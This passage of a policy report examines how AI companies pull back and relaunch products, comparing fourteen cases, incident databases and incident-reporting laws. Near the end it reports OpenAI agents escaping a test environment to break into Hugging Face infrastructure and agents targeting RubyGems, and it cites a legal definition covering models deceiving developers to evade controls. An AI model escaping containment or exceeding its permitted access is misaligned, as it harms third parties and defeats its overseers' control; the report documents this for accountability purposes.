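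Two of the terms could still affect the chatbots indirectly. Meta must keep its default content setting for teenagers, which it says also applies to conversations with Meta AI, though it is unclear whether the legal duty covers those conversations. It must also improve the technology it uses to identify 13- to 17-year-olds who have given an adult's date of birth. The pause also depends on recognising teenagers, so better age checks on Instagram and Facebook should make the pause harder to get round.

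Another term might weaken the protection if the characters return. The time limit and the night block do not apply to direct messages, so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family. If Meta treats chats with AI characters as direct messages, teenagers could talk to the characters during the night block. It is unclear from Meta's list of terms whether the exemption covers these chats.

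### How the companies decide who is a teenager

The size of an age-based pullback depends on how well the company can tell users' ages. Users can easily enter a false date of birth, so both companies also estimate age from other information.

Character.AI built a model that classifies users partly by the characters they choose to talk to, according to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. It combines this classification with other information and outside identity verification services such as Persona. According to Fox Business' *Meta to suspend teens’ access to AI characters amid safety overhaul*, Meta's pause applies to anyone who has given a teenager's birthday and to users who claim to be adults but whom Meta suspects of being younger based on its age prediction technology.

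A model that estimates users' ages can miss teenagers and wrongly flag adults. Suppose a hypothetical service has ten million users, a tenth of them under 18, and its model catches 90% of the teenagers but also flags 5% of the adults. The service would remove 900,000 teenagers and miss 100,000. It would also flag 450,000 adults, a third of everyone flagged. A company might prefer a less strict model because each wrongly flagged adult has to prove their age or leave, which may lose it a paying customer, while a missed teenager costs it nothing unless someone finds out.

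Character.AI estimates users' ages partly from the characters they choose. This should work well for a child who talks to cartoon heroes, but a teenager who seeks out romantic partners or characters from adult dramas would look more like an adult, and these may be the conversations that worry parents most. The chatbot in Garcia's lawsuit was based on a character from a television series for adults, so her son's choice might not have revealed his age. The other information the company uses may make up for this, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

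Bloomberg's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the planned age verification the day after the announcement, even as child safety advocates praised the ban. There is little public evidence on how easily teenagers evade either company's checks, and neither company appears to have published an error rate. A useful test, similar to Reuters' retest of Grok, would be to open accounts with adult birthdays, use them as teenagers would, and record how long the chats stayed available. Testers would have to repeat it because the results would soon be out of date.

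A company can also loosen an age check without telling anyone. If Character.AI or Meta decided that its model flagged too many adults as minors, it could require stronger evidence before blocking an account. Thousands of teenagers might regain access that day, even though the official policy still banned them.

### Lost functions, excluded users and substitutes

Whether a company removed the chat function for everyone or only for teenagers matters a lot for judging what the company has learned, though it makes little difference to a teenager who loses access.

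| Change | Example | Who can still use the original function | How it could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a function | Tagging people in Muse Image | Nobody | A new launch that anyone can see |
| Removing a group of users | Teenagers on Character.AI and in Meta's AI characters | Adults, and teenagers whom the age check misses | A change of policy, or a looser age check |
| Offering a similar function | Stories and videos on Character.AI | Depends on whether the company has also removed the original | The substitute gains features until it does the same job |

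Excluding teenagers makes sense if the danger comes mainly from their age. They may be more easily influenced than adults, and society already restricts many products to adults. But excluding them doesn't fix any fault in the chatbot, and adults can be harmed too, as most of the November 2025 lawsuits over GPT-4o allege. Neither age restriction is evidence that the company has made its characters safer for the remaining users.

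Substitution is harder to judge, because the substitute may keep either the harmless or the harmful part of the original function. Character.AI offered teenagers tools for making videos, stories and streams with its characters. If the danger lies in a private conversation that can go on indefinitely and adapts to whatever the user confides, a short video with the same character removes most of it. An interactive story is closer to a chat, especially when the user can write freely and the character replies personally. An outsider couldn't judge this from the format's name and would have to try the product to see whether a teenager could still use it to confide in a character night after night.

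Teenagers kept the Meta AI assistant, so Meta did not need to build a substitute for the characters. The assistant lacks the characters' ready-made personalities, and Meta has added alerts and stricter settings to it. But people also use general assistants for advice and company, so some of teenagers' conversations with characters may have moved there. Meta could check this by measuring whether teenagers' long personal conversations with the assistant increased after the pause began. Without such figures, it is impossible to say how much the pause reduced the kind of use that critics objected to.

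The new characters Meta has promised could also be a substitute. If they keep to schoolwork, sport and hobbies, they will have the same name as the old characters but lack most of what made those characters companions. News reports would probably still describe this as the return of AI characters for teenagers, although the assistant might by then be the closer replacement for what Meta withdrew.

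## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the two age restrictions on companion chatbots with twelve other AI pullbacks since 2020. It leaves out driving software because recall law governs it, and because Tesla and Waymo mostly updated theirs without taking it out of service. "Pressure" refers to the four grades from unprompted to ordered. A "yes" under "Fault named" means the company itself identified a specific fault.

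| Pullback | Time since launch | Pressure | Fault named | Condition for return | Time to return | What changed | Same failure later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini: images of people | 3 weeks | Criticism | Yes | Vague | 6 months | New model and tests | Only a different fault |
| Grok: image editing | 2 weeks | Threat | No | None | Never fully withdrawn | Partial limits | Yes |
| Muse Image: tagging | 3 days | Criticism | No | None | Not back after 5 months | Function removed | None known |
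| Microsoft Recall | 24 days after announcement | Criticism | No | Vague | 10 months | Off by default, encrypted | In part |
| Apple: news summaries | 3 months | Criticism | No | Vague | 6 months, in a test version | Opt-in and warning | Odd summaries, rate unknown |
| GPT-4o: April 2025 update | 4 days | Criticism | Yes | None | Not back | Older version restored | Yes, in the older version |
| GPT-4o: August 2025 replacement | 15 months | Unprompted | No fault cited | None | Days | Nothing announced | Yes |
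| IBM: face recognition | Years | Criticism | No | None | Not back, but a custom contract in 2023 | General product dropped | None known |
| Amazon: police ban | Years | Criticism | No | End date, later dropped | Still in force | Ban narrowed | Disputed |
| Microsoft: police ban | Years | Criticism | No | A national law | Still in force | Ban widened | None known |
| Facebook: face tagging | Years | Criticism and a lawsuit | No | None | 3 years, for other uses | Narrower purpose | None released |
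| Lee Luda | About a month | Criticism | Not at first | None | Over a year | Cleaned data, new method | None on that scale |
| Character.AI: under-18s | Over a year | Threat | No | None | Not back after a year | Teenagers excluded | Unknown |
| Meta AI characters: teenagers | Over a year | Threat | No | "Ready" | Not back after 10 months | Teenagers excluded | Unknown |

Six of the fourteen products have returned, seven have not, and Grok's image editing was never fully removed. If IBM's British contract counts as a return, seven have returned and six have not.

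Of the six products that returned, three (Gemini's images, Recall and Lee Luda) came back with changes that addressed at least part of the original failure. Meta brought back face recognition for narrower purposes. Apple's summaries and GPT-4o came back without any repair that outsiders could identify.

More of the products may still return, because the pullbacks of Muse Image's tagging function and the two teenage chatbot services are about a year old or less. Seven of the fourteen pullbacks are more than two years old. Four of those have ended in a return, and the other three are the 2020 promises about face recognition.

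Companies seldom gave outsiders much to check. They named a specific fault in only two cases. In five, they stated a condition for return, but none of these conditions included a measurable standard. Amazon set an end date but no condition, then dropped the date.

Research on car recalls suggests that companies learn more when they act without outside pressure. The table cannot show whether the same is true of AI companies, because the only unprompted pullback in it was OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o in August 2025, which OpenAI did not present as a response to a fault.

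### Why so few drugs return

In six of the fourteen AI cases (43%), the product returned. That is about nine times the 5% (4 of 83) that Onakpoya and colleagues found for drugs withdrawn over deaths. But the two rates are not directly comparable, and most of the differences between them make AI returns look more common.

The withdrawn drugs had done more serious harm than the AI products. Doctors had reported a median of nine deaths per drug before its first withdrawal, and one drug, benfluorex, was linked to an estimated 1,300. Most of the AI pullbacks followed embarrassment, invasions of privacy or offensive output. A company can more easily justify bringing back a tool that drew historically inaccurate pictures than a drug that caused severe liver damage.

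Software is also easier to repair than a drug. A drug's maker can usually only try to control who takes it and watch for early signs of harm. Onakpoya and colleagues judged that doctors could adequately monitor patients for the harm in only 10 of the 83 cases.

This difference also affects what counts as a return. A returned drug is normally the same substance, while Gemini's images came back with a different model and still count as a return. If only unchanged products counted, GPT-4o would be the only clear example, with Apple's summaries possibly a second. The rate would then be 7% to 14% of the fourteen cases, much closer to the figure for drugs, although one or two cases are too few to establish a rate.

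Drug makers also need a regulator's permission to bring a drug back, while most of the AI companies could restore their products whenever they liked.

The drug researchers looked for every withdrawal that met their criteria, whereas the fourteen AI pullbacks are well-known cases. A pullback becomes better known when the product returns, because the return brings a second round of news stories. This probably inflates the share of returns among the fourteen.

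### Beyond the famous cases

Databases of AI incidents include many less famous failures. Popchanovska and colleagues took one news article for each of the 9,705 entries in three of these databases. A language model listed the responses reported in each article, then assigned the list up to five of 32 possible labels. It found no reported response in 2,803 articles, and a formatting problem removed nine more, which left 6,893 classified records.

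Restrictive actions, such as disabling a feature or pausing a service in one country, appear in 19.5% to 25.2% of these records, depending on the database. Denial appears in 3.3% to 4.4%. These percentages exclude articles with no reported response, so they overstate how often an incident leads to a restriction. Restrictions make up roughly 14% to 18% of all 9,705 entries. Some restrictions, such as OpenAI's block on ChatGPT in Italy, followed an order, so the share of voluntary pullbacks must be lower.

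The labels are reasonably consistent. Two people labelled 300 records without seeing the model's answers. Popchanovska and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the number of labels two sets shared by the number of different labels used in either. The two people scored 0.66 against each other, and the model scored 0.76 and 0.81 against them. But the people and the model saw only the names of the labels, not their definitions, so they could agree with each other and still misapply a category.

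Two records show how this method can go wrong. One, about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer, received a restriction label because the article also mentioned that Apple had suspended its news summaries. The other, about the technology site CNET, received no restriction label, although the site's owner had paused AI-written articles after readers found errors. CNET was reportedly preparing to use the tool again the next month.

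Relying on the press is a larger problem because it leaves out most internal repairs. Denial is probably undercounted too, because the press rarely writes about a company that stays silent. Popchanovska and colleagues also did not test whether a response was real or effective, so a record of a suspended feature would look the same whether the company rebuilt the feature or restored it unchanged a week later.

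Lasting withdrawals are rarer than restrictions. For *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), Xiao, Zou and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,060 incidents from one of the same databases. Companies or other operators discontinued a product or feature in 47 incidents (4.4%). The system's design changed in 10.6%, and those responsible made a public statement in 51%. Xiao and colleagues add that it is often unclear whether discontinued features stay retired.

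*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) comes closest to giving a wider return rate. Chappidi and Singh searched 2,109 entries in that database for responses such as "suspension" or "withdrawal" and found 143. They judged that in 91 of these, an organisation had abandoned an AI system. The other 52 included systems that organisations had updated or brought back, as well as incidents that did not involve AI systems.

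Even if all 52 were returns, the share would be 36%, below the 43% in the table. The true share of recorded returns must be lower, which supports the suspicion that famous cases overstate how often products come back. But a company can restore a feature without anyone updating the database, so 36% is an upper limit only on the returns that volunteers noticed and recorded. Chappidi and Singh call resurrection "a likely outcome" and give examples such as Uber, which suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued to run them in Pittsburgh.

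### Faded scrutiny

Meta's return to face recognition only partly fits the explanation that companies wait for attention to fade after a pullback. If that were all they did, products should come back little changed once news coverage had dropped. The three-year gap before Meta used face recognition again fits this timing, and the leaked memo about its smart glasses shows that some staff did plan around their critics' attention. But the version that returned in 2024 had a narrower purpose than the old one, and a company that was only waiting would have had no reason to narrow it.

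GPT-4o fits this explanation worst, because OpenAI restored it within days in response to customers' protests. Microsoft's police ban is also hard to explain this way, since the company extended it to a new kind of technology years after the 2020 protests.

Public attention explains why companies pull back AI products better than it explains why they reinstate them. Johnson and colleagues found that owners were significantly more likely to respond promptly to highly visible criticism. Zoom, for example, did not respond to complaints that its virtual backgrounds worked worse for people with darker skin until one user's tweet went viral. It then invited that user to a private call, which convinced the user that Zoom was serious about fixing the problem, but the public never learned what Zoom had committed to.

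### Commercial value

A company has more reason to bring back a product that earns money or attracts users. Seven of the pullbacks affected products or features of obvious value to the company: Gemini's images of people, Grok's image editing, Recall, Apple's summaries, GPT-4o as a whole, Lee Luda and Character.AI's chats. Six of these seven have returned or never fully went away. Of the other seven, only Meta's face recognition has come back.

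This is the clearest pattern in the table, but it depends on judging each product's value after knowing what happened to it. Apple's news summaries, for instance, are a small part of what an iPhone does. Moving them to the less valuable group changes the counts to five of six and two of eight, which is still a large difference.

Character.AI fits the commercial-value explanation worst, because open-ended conversation is its main product, yet it has kept teenagers out for a year. Lawsuits may have made those users unprofitable, but if commercial value includes all legal costs and reputational damage, it can explain any decision a company makes, so no case could count against it.

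Press reports probably understate commercial motives. Chappidi and Singh found 91 abandoned systems in the incident database. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the decisions to abandon them, and a lack of money, staff or other resources contributed to only four. They also surveyed people who build AI systems. Respondents described 17 projects that their organisations had abandoned or that they thought should have been abandoned. Resource constraints were a factor in nine of these and ethical concerns in three. The survey was small and mostly covered projects that had never been released. Such projects have fewer outside critics, so the two groups would differ somewhat even if every company were candid.

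Some of the people surveyed said their organisation might revive an abandoned project if it had "more time" or "better employee bandwidth". Neither condition concerns safety, so a product withdrawn for lack of resources may return once resources are available, even if nobody has studied what was wrong with it.

Commercial value can also determine how much of a product a company withdraws, which may be why Meta dropped only the tagging function from Muse Image.

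### Ease of repair

Perhaps products come back when their faults are easy to fix. Recall's default setting and unencrypted database were specific faults with known remedies, and Microsoft fixed both within a year. A company can also remove the part people object to and keep the rest. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, did this when it dropped facial analysis from its algorithm.

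Apple's summaries fit this explanation worst. Language models still make mistakes when they condense text, and no known repair eliminates them, so the feature should have stayed suspended for much longer than six months. Muse Image is an exception in the other direction, although a recent one. Adding an opt-in is about as easy as a repair can be, yet the tagging function has not returned.

The Grok case shows that having a known repair is not enough, since rival chatbots already had stronger safeguards. Ease of repair is better evidence of the condition a product could return in than of whether the company will make the repair before bringing it back.

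### Outside enforcement

The last explanation is that companies repair products and keep their promises when someone can force them to. The drug alosetron is the best example, since its restrictions lasted 21 years and ended only when the FDA agreed. Lee Luda also fits fairly well, because Scatter Lab's main changes concerned personal data, the only problem the regulator had fined it for.

Gemini least fits the pattern of serious repairs following enforcement, because Google replaced the model without a regulator ordering it to. Enforcement is therefore not necessary for a serious repair, and it may not be sufficient. Tesla's Autopilot recall followed a long federal investigation, yet NHTSA still doubted the remedy.

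Grok had more officials investigating it than any other product in the table, and its safeguards were still failing in June 2026. An open investigation does not compel a company to do anything, so this is weaker evidence against enforcement than it seems. Legal action can also take a lot of time and money. Johnson and colleagues report that after an algorithm cut home care for people in Idaho, their lawyers spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts before winning a settlement.

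Enforcement can also miss the organisation best placed to fix the system. When a court in Arkansas ruled against the state's use of a similar algorithm, the state paid the whole settlement, and the ruling did not stop the outside organisation that had developed the algorithm from supplying other customers.

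## How outsiders can tell a repair from a wait

The fourteen AI pullbacks show how often products return, but most people have to judge a single product that has just come back. Its maker may have repaired it or just waited until fewer people were watching. Either way, the company will probably say that it has listened and that the new version is better. Outsiders therefore need evidence that a company would struggle to produce if it had only waited.

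### Signs ranked by what they cost to fake

The table starts with the cheapest sign. The cost is what a company would pay to show the sign without having repaired anything.

| Sign | Cost of faking it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | Almost nothing | Whether it admits anything specific |
| Conditions for return, stated in advance | Little if they are vague, a longer absence if they are measurable | Whether an outsider could tell that the company had met them |
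| Published cause | Little if it is vague, but tests or lawsuits can expose a specific falsehood | Whether it predicts how a repaired product should behave |
| Change that answers the cause | Engineering work | Whether it addresses the original complaint |
| Data deletion | Loss of something valuable | Whether the company kept the material it could rebuild the data from |
| Binding promise | Fines or damages for breaking it | The exact wording, and who can enforce it |
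| Independent retest | A public failure | Who chose the test cases |
| Same fix in successor products | Paying for the repair again each time | Whether later tests still cover the old fault |

Outsiders could tell from Google's account of the Gemini images how a repaired tool should treat particular requests, but Microsoft's condition for Recall included nothing they could measure.

A sign of repair can require a large sacrifice and still be irrelevant to the problem at hand. Meta gave up something valuable when it deleted its face templates, but deleting data would not stop a chatbot from flattering its users. Explaining the cause of a failure is easier for a company, and it can make testing the repair possible because testers then know where to look.

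The ranking depends partly on the law. A car maker risks a penalty if it gives a false cause in a recall filing, so an explanation there deserves more trust than the same explanation in a blog post.

A fix that carries over to a successor product is the best evidence of institutional learning, because the company has to keep devoting resources to it after press coverage ends. For instance, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to flatter less than GPT-4o. Outsiders have to keep checking whether such fixes last, but several of OpenAI's later safety documents contain no sycophancy score.

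### How much a sign should change the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh a sign:

odds of a repair after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if the company repaired the product ÷ chance if it only waited)

The numbers in this example are invented. An observer starts by thinking that a repair and a wait are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1.

| Sign | Chance if repaired | Chance if only waited | Odds of a repair afterwards | Probability of a repair |
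|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 80% | 80% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Specific published cause | 60% | 30% | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Passed outside retest | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Failed outside retest | 20% | 90% | 2 to 9 | 18% |

The apology doesn't help outsiders tell a repair from a wait, however sincere it sounds, because companies usually apologise in both cases. Passing the retest is strong evidence of a repair, because a company that repaired nothing would rarely pass. Even an observer who started with odds of 1 to 3 (25%) that the company had made a repair would reach 8 to 3 (73%) after a pass.

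A retest loses most of its value if the company can prepare for it. A company that knows the test questions and blocks only those requests, repairing nothing else, might still pass 60% of the time. A pass would then raise the probability of a repair only from 50% to 57%. Testers should therefore write new cases, including indirect versions of requests the company already blocks, as *The Guardian*'s reporters did in their hijab test of Gemini.

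The size of the test matters too. If a chatbot passes 30 attempts in a row, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 10%, because a chatbot with that rate would pass all 30 about 4% of the time. Even a 1% failure rate could mean tens of thousands of failures for a service that handles millions of requests.

An observer can multiply the ratios for several signs only if the signs are independent within each kind of company. For example, a published cause and a press release that repeats it count as one piece of evidence.

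### Why incident counts mislead

Counting incidents before and after a pullback seems simpler than running a test. If a product had six known incidents in the six months before its pullback and three in the six months after its return, the drop looks like a success.

But small numbers often halve by chance. If nothing changed, each of the nine incidents was equally likely to fall in either period, like nine tosses of a coin. There are 2^9 = 512 possible arrangements. The number with three or fewer incidents in the later period is

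1 + 9 + 36 + 84 = 130

and 130/512 is about 25%. An unrepaired product would therefore show a split at least this favourable about a quarter of the time. With 24 incidents before and 12 after, the same halving would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, but few AI products have that many well-documented failures. Incidents also tend to come in clusters, since one fault can cause several, and this makes lopsided splits more common than the coin tosses suggest.

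Companies also tend to pull products back after an unusually bad period. If 100 chatbots each average four incidents every six months, and their counts vary only by chance, about five of them will have eight or more in any six months. If their makers withdraw those five and later bring them back unchanged, the chatbots should average four incidents each in the next six months. The apparent improvement is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. A longer record from before the pullback and a comparison with similar products that stayed on sale both help correct for it.

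Changes in use can hide a decline in safety. If the product in the first example returns only for subscribers, and they make up a quarter of its earlier users, three incidents would be twice the earlier rate per user. Companies seldom publish the usage figures needed to calculate this.

Reporting changes too. Richards and colleagues warn that incident data typically reflects reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur. The AI Incident Database relies almost entirely on English-language media, and a few people submit hundreds of the reports. One of them told the researchers about ending searches for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out.

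Known incidents decline when a company has repaired its product, but also when reporters have lost interest, and this is the most serious problem with using incident counts to tell a repair from a wait. Running the same set of tests at regular intervals is better, because the number of attempts does not depend on the news.

### A timing test

The date of a product's return can help show whether the company repaired it or waited for attention to fade. An observer can list the repair milestones, such as a redesign, a new model or a completed outside test, track news coverage of the original failure month by month, and check whether the return followed a milestone or a fall in coverage.

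| | Coverage still heavy | Coverage has fallen |
|---|---|---|
| Return soon after a repair milestone | Suggests a repair | Suggests a repair if the company had already let quiet months pass |
| Return without a repair milestone | Suggests another motive, such as customer demand | Suggests a wait |

Google restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people when it released a new model, months after most press coverage had ended. The new model therefore explains the timing better than the drop in coverage does. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days without repairing it, which is consistent with a response to customer demand.

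Release schedules and legal settlements can also explain when a feature returns. Apple's news summaries returned in a test version of its yearly iPhone software, so Apple may have timed their return to fit its release schedule. Meta began using face recognition again about three months after it settled with Texas. Observers should therefore also note product launches, court dates and settlements.

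The test works best if the observer writes down in advance what would count as a milestone. Otherwise, the observer can too easily find some technical announcement shortly before any return. A company can also hold a finished repair until a convenient date, or announce a trivial change as a milestone. The timing test is therefore weaker than a retest, and one case is rarely enough to tell a repair from a wait. With several dozen cases, researchers could estimate whether a return becomes more likely in the month after a milestone or in the month after coverage drops.

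Outsiders would need a good measure of news coverage. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, suggested using the number of reports on an incident as a proxy for public interest. Richards and colleagues found that this does not work in practice, because the number depends heavily on how much effort one submitter makes. Counting stories in a fixed group of news outlets would be more reliable.

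### What companies volunteer

Outsiders usually have little information to apply these methods to. Even the finding that only 5.8% of new incidents in the database have an official response overstates how open companies are. Richards and colleagues read the 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, that editors had tagged as responses. Only five met the database's definition of a public, official response from those allegedly responsible.

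Many of the others recorded what victims, legislators or campaigners had said. Some included a company's remarks to a journalist or regulator, which often blamed the user or another company. For example, after a hospital tool for predicting sepsis performed worse than advertised, a spokesperson for its developer pointed out that customers could tailor the model themselves.

Even in the official responses, companies said they intended to improve but didn't explain what they had learned. That judgement is a little harsh on Google, because Richards and colleagues describe its short post on X about Gemini, not the fuller explanation that Raghavan published. The database may omit the best response to an incident as well as the repair.

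Companies do not seem to be more forthcoming when their identity is known. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of incidents with a tagged response. A company's response may depend more on who complains. Microsoft published a blog post when its chatbot Tay abused users, but opened an investigation within a month when one of its AI products harmed an organisation. These two incidents come from a biased sample, so they are only weak evidence of a pattern.

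### What incident laws require

The EU and California now require some AI developers to report serious failures to officials, and New York will do so from January 2027. These laws focus on the most capable models and, in the United States, on catastrophic harm.

| | EU AI Act: general-purpose models | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
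| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Must the report cover corrective measures? | Yes | No | No |
| Public summary | None under the reporting duty | Yearly and anonymised, from 2027 | Yearly and anonymised, from 2028 |
| Separate notice of a relaunch | No | No | No |

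The EU duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, providers must report serious incidents and the measures they take to address them. A withdrawal made in response to such an incident should therefore appear in the report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that companies that sign a more detailed voluntary code of practice agree to track, document and correct serious incidents throughout a model's life.

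A second EU duty, under Article 73, will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main rules for many of these systems to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 will have little to apply to before December 2027. The delay also covers the duty to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules.

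California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "critical safety incident" must involve one of the following:

- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage
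- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

None of the fourteen AI pullbacks clearly meets this definition. A developer that must report an incident gives its date, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The report need not include the cause or the repair. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The yearly summary will combine incidents and remove companies' names, so an outsider could not use it to check a particular relaunch.

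New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same definition but sets the shorter deadline. In both states, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority to an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The final New York law dropped an earlier proposal for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

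The California and New York laws both come close to covering a relaunch. They require a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and any involvement of outside evaluators. But a company that brought a model back would apparently owe a new report only if it had rebuilt the model. Large developers also decide for themselves, in their published safety frameworks, how much change counts as substantial.

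Another provision bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless they acted reasonably and in good faith. Falsely claiming to have fixed a dangerous hacking ability could therefore break the law, but falsely claiming to have fixed sycophancy probably would not, at least under these two laws.

### The first tests of the reporting duties

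In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal security evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that EU law required a report in this case but might not in future ones. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. California's law did not cover the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

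A duty to report also depends on the company's judgement of what is serious. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report about an earlier episode, in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had made the episode public. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv noted that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report.

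Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other firms, while lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches. The outcome may clarify what companies have to report, but it will not give the public a right to read the reports.

### Permission to relaunch

*Deployment corrections*, the 2023 proposal by O'Brien and colleagues, goes further than any of these laws. It recommends that developers set up a formal process for authorising a model's return. The developer would first test whether the repair works and whether it has caused new problems, ideally with outside auditors and red teams. The bar for returning a model that had shown it could cause a catastrophe would be "extremely high". If no robust repair existed, the developer would retire the model or work with government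 and other companies on a wider response.

The developer would also investigate the root cause and why its earlier checks had missed it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest inviting outsiders into this review, possibly competitors, because they have the expertise to notice a weak explanation. They also recommend that service contracts allow for emergencies, so that a developer is not under pressure to restore a dangerous model to keep a promise of uninterrupted service.

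Parts of the proposal now exist, though not necessarily because of it. California requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and New York will soon do the same. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for investigating and disclosing unexpected model behaviour, and was accompanied by six reports from the previous six months. Outsiders could use such reports to learn what caused a problem, which they need to know for a retest. But none of these measures requires anyone outside the company to approve a product's return after a voluntary pullback, as the FDA approved the return of the drug alosetron.

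The full procedure would be excessive for most of the products compared here, because O'Brien and colleagues designed it for catastrophic risks. Deciding whether Apple may summarise headlines again, for example, does not require a panel of auditors. In such cases, it would be enough for the company to publish a short notice of what failed, what it changed, how it tested the change and how often the product still fails.

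### Objections to compulsory disclosure

Air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and McGregor attributes part of that improvement to the aviation industry investigating and recording its failures. Better aircraft and training also contributed, so the figure does not measure the effect of disclosure alone. AI companies have reasonable objections to publishing as much as aviation does.

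One objection to publishing a detailed account of a fault is that it can teach attackers to exploit it. Software companies already deal with this through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected companies first and publishes after they have had time to make a repair. A public catalogue of security flaws held more than 141,000 entries by 2020. Coordinated disclosure answers the objection when a repair exists, but it works less well for language models, because some weaknesses have no complete repair and a rival's model may share them. In those cases, a company could publish its failure rate and withhold the method of attack, since users most need to know the rate.

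Litigation is harder to deal with. Lawyers can use a candid explanation against the company that wrote it, which gives the company a reason to write a vague one. Legislators could bar courts from using the explanation as evidence, as US law does with the NTSB's conclusions about accident causes. That would be unfair to victims if it also hid the underlying facts, so the protection should cover only the company's later analysis and leave its original emails and test results available to the courts.

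The third worry is that requiring disclosure could lead to fewer voluntary pullbacks. If withdrawing a product triggers an embarrassing report, a company may leave it running or describe the withdrawal as routine maintenance. Legislators could avoid much of this by tying the duty to report to something other than the withdrawal. US car makers must report a safety defect once they have identified it, so they cannot escape the duty by leaving the cars on the road. For AI products, the duty could begin with the relaunch, so that a company could pull a product quickly without explaining itself but would have to publish its report before restoring the product.

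A law that imposed a duty on relaunches would still need to define "relaunch" carefully. xAI never fully withdrew Grok's image editing, and Character.AI could readmit many teenagers just by loosening its age check. If the law covered only announced relaunches, a company could avoid it by restoring the product a little at a time.
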